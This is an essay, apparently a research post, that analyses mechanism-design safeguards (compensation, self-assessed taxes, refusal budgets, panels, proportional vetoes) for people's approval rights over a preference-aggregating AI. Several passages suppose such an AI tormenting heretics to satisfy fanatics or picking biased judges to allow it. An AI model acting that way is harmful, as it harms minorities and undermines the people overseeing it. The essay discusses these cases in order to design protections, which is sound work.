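Calabresi and Melamed point out that legal writers had overlooked the rule in the bottom right-hand corner.

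Calabresi and Melamed favour compensation mainly where bargaining beforehand is too difficult. A driver can't negotiate in advance with everybody he might run over. But a thief knows whose property he wants, so he could have made an offer. If the law let him keep the goods for a price set by a court, his willingness to pay that price wouldn't show that they were worth more to him than to their owner. Calabresi and Melamed think the argument is even stronger for people's bodies.

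By this reasoning Dave should have a right to refuse. The AI needs only his consent and can easily ask for it, and no court can tell what his character is worth to him. After the AI had changed him, he might well call any compensation generous, but that wouldn't show it was adequate. Compensation suits a road past a thousand houses much better, because any of a thousand people could hold out and there is at least some evidence of what traffic noise costs them.

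Even where compensation is suitable, setting the wrong price can make it worse than a right to refuse. Segal and Whinston study a rule that lets one person take something from another at a fixed price. If both people's values are equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the best price is 0.5, the owner's expected loss. But a price very close to 0 or 1 does worse than plain ownership. For example, letting Bo break Steve's quiet for 0.99 is worse than letting Steve refuse. The 0.99 price improves what Steve can expect without a deal and leaves Bo no worse off, so a bargain has to offer the two of them more in total.

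Segal and Whinston also consider a polluter with many victims. To minimise the outside subsidy, total compensation should equal the total expected harm, but one victim should receive all of it. With a hundred residents and a total expected loss of 50, one resident would be due 50 and the other 99 nothing. This leaves fewer people with a strong reason to hold out, but it does not compensate most of the neighbourhood. Dworczak and Muir (2023), in *A mechanism-design approach to property rights*, ask instead which rights best encourage investment. They too find that full control is usually not the best choice, and that a menu of at most two kinds of right is enough, including an option to own the thing at a preset price.

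### Naming your own price

A court that awards compensation has to guess what Steve's quiet is worth to him. Under the usual form of a *self-assessed tax*, often called a Harberger tax after the economist Arnold Harberger, Steve declares the value himself, pays a percentage of it as tax, and must sell to anyone who offers that much. Overcoming Bias' *Yay Stability Rents* explains that announcing a sale price in effect gives other people an option to buy. Steve can reduce his tax by declaring a lower value, but he then risks having to sell his quiet for less than it is worth to him.

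Suppose his quiet is worth v to him, and the best offer he will get for it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If he declares p and the tax rate is t, his expected gain compared with keeping his quiet untaxed is

(p − v)(100 − p)/100 − tp,

which is largest when p = 50 + v/2 − 50t.

| What quiet is worth to Steve | What he declares without the tax | What he declares with a 60% tax |
|---|---|---|
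| 20 | 60 | 30 |
| 40 | 70 | 40 |
| 80 | 90 | 60 |

Without the tax, Steve always overstates. At a 60% rate, he is honest if his quiet is worth 40 to him, but he still overstates if it is worth 20. If it is worth 80, he declares only 60, pays 36 in tax, and has a 40% chance of having to sell for less than 80. Any single rate has this problem, because the rate that makes him honest depends on the value he is supposed to reveal. The tax also takes most from the people who care most. That may be acceptable for land, but if an approval right were taxed this way, Dave would have to pay every year to stay as he is, and anyone who could afford his declared price could have him changed.

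### A bargaining club for AI agents

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, combines several of these ideas. He imagines that everybody has an AI agent that knows their wishes in detail, such as that they tolerate loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays. A delivery truck's agent might pay the residents of a street for the truck's fumes, or choose another route if a child with asthma makes the price too high. To deal with holdouts, homeowners who face a new building could form a bargaining club. Each would privately enter the lowest sum they would accept, and software would turn these figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to the developer. Krier says that homeowners wouldn't benefit from inflating their figures, because doing so might prevent the deal and everyone receives the same clearing price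 anyway.

This is wrong about the owner whose stated minimum sets the price. Suppose three owners have minimums of 10, 20 and 60, and the developer would pay up to 200 for all three plots. A common price must be at least 60 for all three to sell, so he pays 180. If the third owner states a minimum of 65 instead, he pays 195, which is still within his limit, and she gains 5.

She has a reason to overstate her minimum even if she doesn't know the developer's limit. If she answers honestly, she is paid exactly her minimum, so the sale leaves her no better off. If she thinks the limit is equally likely to be anything between 180 and 240, her best choice is to ask for 70, and the deal then fails half the time.

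A common price can also block a good deal even when everyone is honest. The three plots are together worth 90 to their owners, but a developer who would pay up to 150 won't pay the 180 that a common price requires. In the group of a hundred residents, the largest loss is about 0.99 on average, so paying every resident that amount would cost the factory's owner about 99, more than the 60 the factory is worth.

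Krier's claim does hold if the owner who sets the price isn't one of the sellers. A developer who needs only two of the three plots can buy the two cheapest and pay 60 for each, the price the third owner named. Neither seller can raise that price by padding their own figure. But this works only when one plot can replace another, and nobody can replace Dave.

Krier adds two safeguards against people who name absurd prices. The first is a fee on the value they claim, similar to a Harberger tax. A one-time 10% fee would cost the third owner an extra 0.5 for asking 65, much less than the 5 she gains. If she had to pay it every year while negotiations continued, it would eventually deter her. But even if she were honest, she would pay six times as much as the owner whose minimum is 10, only because she minds selling more.

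His second safeguard is that people who veto a project must reimburse everyone else's losses. This resembles the fourth of Calabresi and Melamed's rules, under which Bo may stop the drumming if he pays Steve. To block the building, the third owner would have to pay 170, which is the developer's 200 minus the 30 that the other two plots are worth to their owners. She would not pay that to save a plot worth 60 to her, so a bluff would be pointless. However, the developer would then have a reason to claim a loss of 300. Under the pivot payment, she would also pay 170, but this problem is avoided because the developer doesn't receive the money.

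Reimbursement would reverse an approval right by making its holder pay to refuse. If a billion people each said they would pay a cent to have Dave changed, he would owe them $10 million for staying as he is. Heretics would have to compensate fanatics for the lost pleasure of punishing them. Krier probably wouldn't accept this, since he wants the state to keep protecting people from violence and defining their basic rights, and says some things can't have a price. But then somebody has to decide which refusals are free before the agents start to bargain, which reopens the dispute about scope.

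### What money does not measure

All these schemes measure how much people care by how much they would pay. If the same noise bothers two people equally, but one would pay $10,000 to stop it and the other can afford only $100, a pivot payment gives the richer one a hundred times the influence. Clarke's argument assumes that wealth doesn't affect what people will pay for a shared good. Lü (2025) notes in *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* that Coase's claim that it doesn't matter who starts with a right needs a similar assumption. The right itself also affects wealth. Calabresi and Melamed observe that even if everybody starts with the same amount of money, a right to make noise leaves the noisemaker richer than the hermit who has to buy silence from him.

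Krier accepts that a poor farmer may sell his right to clean air cheaply because he needs the cash. He suggests that governments provide everyone with a basic agent, or with credits to spend on computing. This would give the farmer a better negotiator, but he would still need the cash. Krier would also give everyone an equal vote on some community decisions, regardless of wealth. This protects the poor better but doesn't help a person whom the majority wants to change. In comments on the Cosmos Institute's site, one reader of his essay feared that people with more powerful agents could cheat the payment system itself. Another remarked that much of this pricing is already possible and that people hate it.

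Some people would object to a price on Dave's character even if everyone were equally rich. Calabresi and Melamed discuss several reasons for forbidding a sale. One is that other people suffer when they see someone sell a kidney or sell himself into slavery. A supporter of approval rights can't easily give this reason, because such distress is itself a nosy preference. A better reason is that people may want to protect themselves from their own future decisions, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. Lena might want a rule that stops her from selling Karl her approval in a month when she can't pay the rent.

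An AI that acted on the wishes of all humanity would face a more basic difficulty, because these payments need a currency that everyone values. A fanatic who cares only about punishing heretics would give up all his money without regret, so a charge gives him no reason to moderate his claims until he runs out. The devotee of ancient Egyptian religion would accept no compensation for the wrong temple, and so can't name a price. Money might also lose its value to everyone. A person who expects the AI to provide nearly everything people want for free has no reason to fear a million-dollar fine when she reports her preferences.

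The AI could try to compare the strength of people's wishes without using money. It would then have to decide how much one person's wish counts against another's, as the AI that rescaled everyone's utility function did when it let Bob outweigh 50 billion people. If it treats the worst outcome each person can imagine as equally bad, Steve's wish about the road may count for a lot, because he has led a sheltered life and can't imagine much that is worse. If it measures wishes by what people would give up for them, his may count for very little, because he has hardly anything to give up.

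## Which safeguards work without money?

People with hardly anything to give up can still hold a right if using it is free. But free refusals are easy to misuse, so a designer who keeps them free has to limit them in another way. She can restrict which wishes people may refuse, or how many, and she can change what happens after a refusal.

### A short list of protected matters

Before the AI adopts anyone's preferences, the designer could publish a list of the matters on which people may refuse others' wishes, limited to their own bodies, minds and intimate lives. Steve could then no longer claim that the road is his concern, or strike out Cy's preference about the spare room. Dave could still refuse the wish to change him, because it is about his mind.

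The list stops most exaggerated scope claims, but people can still bluff about the things on it. Vera's blood is part of her body, so she can still demand 6 from her neighbours before she gives any. An honest person also loses out if the list omits what matters most to her. A widow might care more about her husband's grave than about her own health, but the grave isn't part of her body, mind or intimate life.

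People will also argue about what the listed matters cover. Steve could say that traffic noise will ruin his sleep, and therefore his health. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) suggests that a body with veto power should state in advance what does and doesn't trigger a veto. In its example, the body may veto research that applies directly to autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, if there is further evidence such as funding from a defence agency, but not research with clear civilian uses and no sign of a military one. A list for approval rights could likewise say that a wish concerns Steve's body if carrying it out means touching him, and that noise doesn't count.

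That wording would defeat Steve's claim, but it wouldn't protect the heretics. In the "lesser punishment" that Cederborg imagines, the AI torments other minds that the heretic cares about, without ever touching her. A clever AI trying to hurt someone can probably find a way that isn't on any list, so the list needs at least one entry that covers harm by any means.

### Who would rule on disputes?

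Somebody has to apply the list. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* warns against giving a veto to a single official, who may act from personal bias, political motives or the interests of an institution. A panel is safer, but whoever appoints its members can control the results. If a majority elects them, they may well share the majority's dislike of Dave's knuckles. The AI shouldn't appoint them after it has adopted people's wishes about one another, because if those wishes made it want to hurt the heretics, it would have a reason to choose judges who would allow it.

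The designer could draw the panel by lot and let a single vote in Dave's favour uphold his refusal. Suppose nine people in ten want Dave changed, and that panellists vote for what they want instead of applying the list. A random panel of nine will almost certainly have a majority against him, but he loses only if all nine are against him, which happens 39% of the time. With 25 panellists, he loses 7% of the time.

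The same rule that protects unpopular people from a biased panel also makes weak claims easier to win. If each panellist has a 10% chance of accepting Steve's argument about the road, at least one of the 25 will accept it 93% of the time. A designer could use the generous rule for wishes to change a person and a simple majority for roads, but then Steve and his neighbours will argue about which rule applies.

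In Li and colleagues' model of a royal council, judges could replace an individual veto only if they had close ties to the potential victims and couldn't join the council later. A panel here would likewise have to include people whom others often want to change, and bar all panellists from benefiting from their rulings. Such a panel would protect Dave better, though it might be too sympathetic to Steve.

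### Refusing only harm

The designer could let people refuse only wishes that aim at harming them, instead of listing protected matters. This needs a test for what a wish aims at. One possible test is whether the person who has the wish would still be satisfied if the AI could fulfil it without hurting anybody.

| Wish | Would a harmless version satisfy it? | May the person it is about refuse it? |
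|---|---|---|
| Fanatics want heretics to suffer | No | Yes |
| Cy wants Bo to have the spare room | Yes, if Steve gets a room elsewhere | No |
| The village wants Vera's blood for a vaccine | Yes | No |
| Karl wants Lena to stay sober | Yes | No |
| Everyone else wants Dave to lose his liking for knuckle-cracking | Yes, if he is happy afterwards | No |

The rule passes the test of the fanatics, because it lets the heretics exclude the maximum punishment, as the broader rule in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* does. The rule also settles the spare room dispute. Cy's preference counts, Bo wins by 4 to 3, and Steve can't change the result by refusing.

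It also ends most holdouts and blackmail, but sometimes at the expense of the person it should protect. Vera can't demand money for her approval if the AI doesn't need it, but then the AI doesn't need approval from someone whose faith forbids giving blood either. Karl no longer has to threaten Lena with dismissal, because the AI counts his wish without asking her. Dave loses all protection, because the people who want to change him would be delighted if he enjoyed the result.

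The test also fails to catch an inquisitor who thinks that pain will save a heretic's soul. He would be happy to see her saved painlessly, so his wish counts as harmless. The designer could fix this by also letting people refuse wishes that use their suffering as a means. The heretic could then refuse the inquisitor's wish, but Vera could refuse the needle and start bargaining again, unless the rule excluded small harms.

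Much therefore depends on who decides what counts as harm. Steve could decide that losing the room harms him, and other people could decide that Dave is better off cured.

### Making people choose what to refuse

A person who can refuse as often as she likes, without penalty, has no reason to reveal which refusals matter to her. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, get this information without money by rationing strong claims, so that someone who uses one on a trivial matter can't use it on an important one.

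In their simplest example, two people must choose between two options. Each prefers one option, either strongly (by 2) or weakly (by 1), and all the possibilities are equally likely. If the two disagree, the one who cares more should win. But both will then say 2, so all they can do is toss a coin. Now suppose they face two such decisions and each may say 2 only once. Someone who cares strongly about one decision and weakly about the other does best to be honest, because swapping her claims would make her more likely to win the decision she cares less about.

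One safeguard groups many decisions together and requires each person to claim each strength of preference as often as people typically feel it. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that as the number of decisions grows, the results approach those of complete honesty. Someone who is as truthful as this quota allows gets nearly what she would get if everybody were honest, whatever the others do, and groups gain almost nothing by colluding. The scheme doesn't require comparing one person's feelings with another's.

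Budgets force some lies, because a person may feel strongly more often than her budget allows. The share of such lies shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of decisions, so halving it takes four times as many decisions. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, loosened one of the theorem's bounds but confirmed that the share of lies still approaches zero as K grows.

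The proof assumes that people's preferences are independent, that the benefits of different decisions add up, and that the designer knows how often people feel strongly. In practice, she would have to link a limited number of decisions and guess the frequencies. For this case, Ball and Kattwinkel (2023), in *Quota Mechanisms*, derive a limit on how large the errors from such quotas can be and show that no other scheme without payments can guarantee a lower limit. They also calculate how much damage a wrong guess does.

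### Three refusals out of ten

Suppose other people have ten wishes about Erin, which would harm her by 9, 7, 6, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0 if the AI counted them. With an unlimited right to refuse, she can reject the first eight because she dislikes them and the last two because somebody might pay her to change her mind. If she may refuse only three, her best choice is the three most harmful, which spares her 22 of the 31 units of harm.

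The limit also means that bluffing requires giving something up. If Erin holds out over a wish that does her no harm, she has to accept the one that leaves her 6 worse off, so holding out is worthwhile only if she gains more than 6 from it. Steve would likewise have to use up a refusal to keep Cy's preference from counting, and if he has better uses for it, he will let Bo have the room.

Now suppose that four of the ten wishes are grave and would each do Erin 100 units of harm. She can refuse three of them, but the fourth will ruin her life. If each wish about a person has a 10% chance of being grave, independently of the others, about 1.3% of people will face more than three grave wishes, or roughly 100 million people in a world of eight billion. If the chance is 50%, as it might be for a member of a hated minority, the share is 83%. Fanatics could also use up a heretic's refusals on purpose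 by sending her four versions of the same cruel wish.

Jackson and Sonnenschein consider a seller with similar bad luck, who faces 500 linked sales and might happen to value her goods highly in every one. The budget would force her to claim low values in many of them and sell at a loss. Jackson and Sonnenschein solve this by letting each person withdraw at the end, but only from all 500 sales at once. If people could withdraw from single sales, in some settings they could lie selectively and then drop the deals that went badly.

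An unlimited approval right allows this sort of selective withdrawal. If withdrawing instead cancels everything, it works like the liberum veto, which cancelled all the laws of a Sejm session. In Jackson and Sonnenschein's scheme, an honest person very rarely wants to withdraw, because she almost always benefits from the whole set of deals. But that is little reassurance if millions of people take part and any one of them can cancel everything, or if a foreign government pays someone to do it.

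It is safer to keep the gravest harms outside the budget. Erin could refuse wishes to torture her or alter her mind as often as necessary, and use her three refusals on everything else. People would then have a reason to describe ordinary wishes as grave, so this works only if the exempt category is narrow and somebody polices it. The budget does little to stop Vera from blocking the vaccine, because she needs only one refusal to do so and may well value that refusal more than any other.

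### Budgets in the laboratory

Engelmann and Grimm tested rationed claims on students in *Mechanisms for Efficient Voting with Private Information about Preferences* (2008). In each round, two players disagreed about a project, and only the winner earned anything. Each player's prize was 30 or 60 pence, and the other player couldn't see which. Each said whether their preference was weak or strong. The stronger claim won, and a coin toss settled ties.

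In a game played by students, two honest players each earn 26.25 pence a round on average, compared with 22.5 if both always claim a strong preference. But a liar with an honest partner earns 33.75. The students overwhelmingly exaggerated when they met a new random partner each round. When they could claim a strong preference in only 20 of the 40 rounds, they captured nearly all the achievable gains. Playing repeatedly with the same partner didn't significantly improve honesty, but letting players choose their partners did.

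Engelmann and Grimm also point out two practical difficulties. Somebody has to enforce the budgets, and people have a reason to claim to care a lot about almost everything so that they get a bigger budget. Dave, who really does have to refuse thousands of wishes, would have trouble proving that he isn't exaggerating.

*Storable votes*, proposed by the economist Alessandra Casella, let people concentrate their influence instead of rationing a particular claim. Each voter gets a stock of votes for a series of yes-or-no decisions and may cast several on the same one. In *An experimental study of storable votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2006), students obtained on average 93% of the available gain over ordinary voting, although most didn't follow the theoretically best strategy. It was enough that they cast more votes on decisions they cared more about.

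The gain from storable votes over ordinary voting varied with group size. As a share of the most that voting could achieve over settling disagreements at random, it was 38% in groups of two, where ordinary voting often ends in a tie, and 4% in groups of six, while groups of three lost 3%. Ordinary voting already works well in a group of three, and with storable votes a single member who has saved votes can win the last decision without caring much about it.

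Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2005), in *Minorities and Storable Votes*, give an example of a minority that would otherwise lose every time. In it, 55 people disagree with 45 on three issues. The issues are worth 3, 2 and 1 to each member of the majority, and 1, 2 and 3 to each member of the minority. Suppose everyone has three votes. If the majority spreads its votes evenly, the minority can put all its votes on the third issue and win by 135 to 55. The 45 winners gain 3 each, while the 55 losers lose only 1 each. The majority could use 136 of its 165 votes to stop this, but that would leave it only 29 for the two issues it cares about more.

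In the experiments, committees always had three members on one side and two on the other. The minority won 20 to 25% of decisions when everyone on the same side felt equally strongly, and about 15% when they didn't. Under ordinary majority voting it would never have won. The total benefit rose by 2 percentage points on average in the first case, but fell by almost 10 points in the second.

A majority that cares intensely can still outvote the minority, so storable votes wouldn't protect the heretics from a large and hateful sect. Casella, Palfrey and Riezman leave basic rights to the constitution and the courts, and use storable votes for preferences that a majority persistently neglects. An approval right could make a similar distinction by allowing unlimited refusals for grave harms and a limited number for lesser ones.

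### Changing what happens after a refusal

Vera's power to bargain comes from the default outcome. The vaccine is worth 10 to her neighbours and 2 to her, and without her blood they all get nothing. Suppose the AI could make a weaker vaccine from another source, worth 7 to the neighbours and 1 to Vera. The neighbours would then give up at most 3 for her blood instead of 10. Vera would also lose less by refusing, which makes her threat more credible, but she could gain much less from it.

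The designer could also make the default worse for the person who refuses. Suppose that if Ann, Bo and Steve can't agree about the road, the AI closes the existing lane, which would make each of them worse off by 5. The road would make Steve worse off by only 4, so he will now accept it. But if the traffic would really make him worse off by 6, he has to choose between two bad outcomes, although he never bluffed. An unpleasant default also allows blackmail. If Bo hardly used the lane, he could threaten to block every plan until the others gave him what he wanted.

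A deadline keeps people from holding out forever, but the result depends on who makes the last offer. If Vera's neighbours make it, they can offer her next to nothing, and she will accept because she wants the vaccine too. If Vera makes it, she can demand almost 10. Letting the people who need the approval make the last offer therefore defeats a blackmailer. But when they don't know how bad giving blood would be for her, they may offer her too little even if she is honest, as the factory owner did when he offered Steve 30 for his clean air.

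The designer must also decide how to treat people who don't respond to a request before the deadline. Counting silence as consent allows the AI to alter someone who never saw the request, while counting it as refusal lets anyone block a decision by ignoring it. Silence should probably count as refusal for changes to a person and as consent for small matters that people can reverse later.

### How many objectors should it take?

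A designer can also require more than one refusal to block a wish. In the village of a thousand people who are each 99% likely to approve, a wish about everybody almost never gets unanimous approval. If blocking it takes 20 refusals, it fails only about once in 300 cases. A single holdout then has hardly any power, since her refusal matters only when exactly 19 other people refuse. Paying people to block a wish also becomes more expensive. If their prices are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the cheapest 20 refusals together cost about 210 times as much as the cheapest one.

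For votes between two options, *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority* cites a proof by Schmitz and Tröger that qualified majority voting produces the most welfare among rules that treat voters alike and never reward lying. The right threshold depends on people's preferences. If each opponent of a road loses four times as much as each supporter gains, the road is worth building only when more than 80% of people support it.

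However, thresholds give the majority back its power over the individual. With a threshold of 20 objectors, nineteen heretics in the village could all refuse a wish to punish them, and the AI would still count it. Dave could never reach that threshold, because he is the only person who objects to changing him. A threshold makes sense for a wish about the whole village, such as which side of the road to drive on, but not for a wish about one villager.

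Political theorists have looked for a rule between a majority threshold and an individual veto. Under the economist Hervé Moulin's *proportional veto*, a group can strike out a share of the options equal to its share of the population. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) applies this to statements that an AI drafts for a divided public. A group with 30% of the people can block a statement if all its members prefer more than 70% of the possible statements to it. One way to find an acceptable statement is to let each person in turn strike out an equal share of those that remain.

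Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, note that if people could veto more than their proportional share of the options, together they might reject them all, as ten people could if each struck out more than a tenth. The paper compares several rules on real and simulated preferences. A majority threshold accepted at least one option that a minority could have blocked with its proportional share of vetoes in 50 of 319 cases about AI answers to ethical questions, and in 37 of 60 cases about who should receive a kidney. A version of the proportional veto avoided this, but in all 60 kidney cases it accepted at least one option that fewer than half the people approved of.

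Dong and colleagues' compromise lets a minority of s people out of n strike out a share s/(n − s) of the options. A group of 10 in 100 can strike out 11%, and a group of 40 can strike out 67%. In the tests, this rule protected minorities and never accepted an option without majority support. But Dong and colleagues assume that people are truthful, so they don't show how well the rule withstands manipulation. *k-Approval Veto* (2025) also finds that strong protection for minorities greatly reduces welfare, and offers designers a scale for choosing how much of each they want.

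Proportional vetoes suit groups much better than individuals. According to *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026), researchers have applied them to choosing sites for wind farms and to managing spent nuclear fuel, where every option affects many people. One person among eight billion could strike out only one eight-billionth of the options, which won't help Dave if the AI changes him in half of all the futures it considers.

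The strength of a veto also depends on the range of options. In an example from Chooi and colleagues, an AI writes neutral statements 99% of the time and insults a minority the other 1%. Slightly more than 1% of the population can block the insults. If somebody adjusts the AI so that 40% of its statements are insulting, blocking them all takes more than 40% of the population. A hostile designer could therefore weaken everyone's veto without changing the voting rule.

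### Drawing lots

When the rules can't decide between two people's claims, the AI can draw lots. If Steve and Bo each refuse the other's supporter and then tie over the spare room, a coin toss gives neither of them a reason to exaggerate. Letting one randomly drawn ballot decide also makes lying pointless, though it may miss a compromise that nearly everyone likes.

Limits on what people may put on the ballot matter more than the draw. A real lottery would give the fanatics the same threat that PCEV's imaginary one does, even if nobody lied. The threat disappears if the ballot excludes wishes to harm people.

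Lotteries also protect lone individuals poorly. If the AI draws one ballot at random from everyone's votes on Dave's habit, he has a one in eight billion chance of keeping it. Lotteries are a poor way to settle scope claims too. If the AI tossed a coin over every disputed claim, a baseless one would succeed half the time, and people would dispute everything.

The table compares the safeguards against the four kinds of manipulation. Misreports here include refusals that people make only to change a result.

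| Safeguard | Exaggerated scope claims | Misreports | Holdouts | Blackmail | Cost to an honest holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of protected matters | Stops most | Stops false refusals on unlisted matters | Stops those on unlisted matters | Stops that on unlisted matters | She can't refuse wishes about anything else |
| Independent panel | Stops weak claims if members are impartial | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Members may share the majority's dislike of her |
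| Refusing only harm | Stops most, unless any loss counts as harm | Stops refusals made to win shared things | Stops most | Stops most | Other people can have her changed if they mean well |
| Budget of refusals | Makes minor claims costly | Makes minor false refusals costly | Stops small ones | Little effect on one very valuable refusal | She may run out when she has many enemies |
| Worse default for the refuser | Makes them less profitable | Makes false refusals costly | Weakens them | Weakens it, unless others fear the default more | She suffers for refusing sincerely |
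| Required number of objectors | One claim can't block a decision | One false refusal rarely matters | Stops lone holdouts | Stops lone blackmailers | A majority can override her |
| Lottery among harmless options | Encourages them if it settles scope disputes | Stops lies about preferences | Little effect | Little effect | Chance decides, however much she cares |
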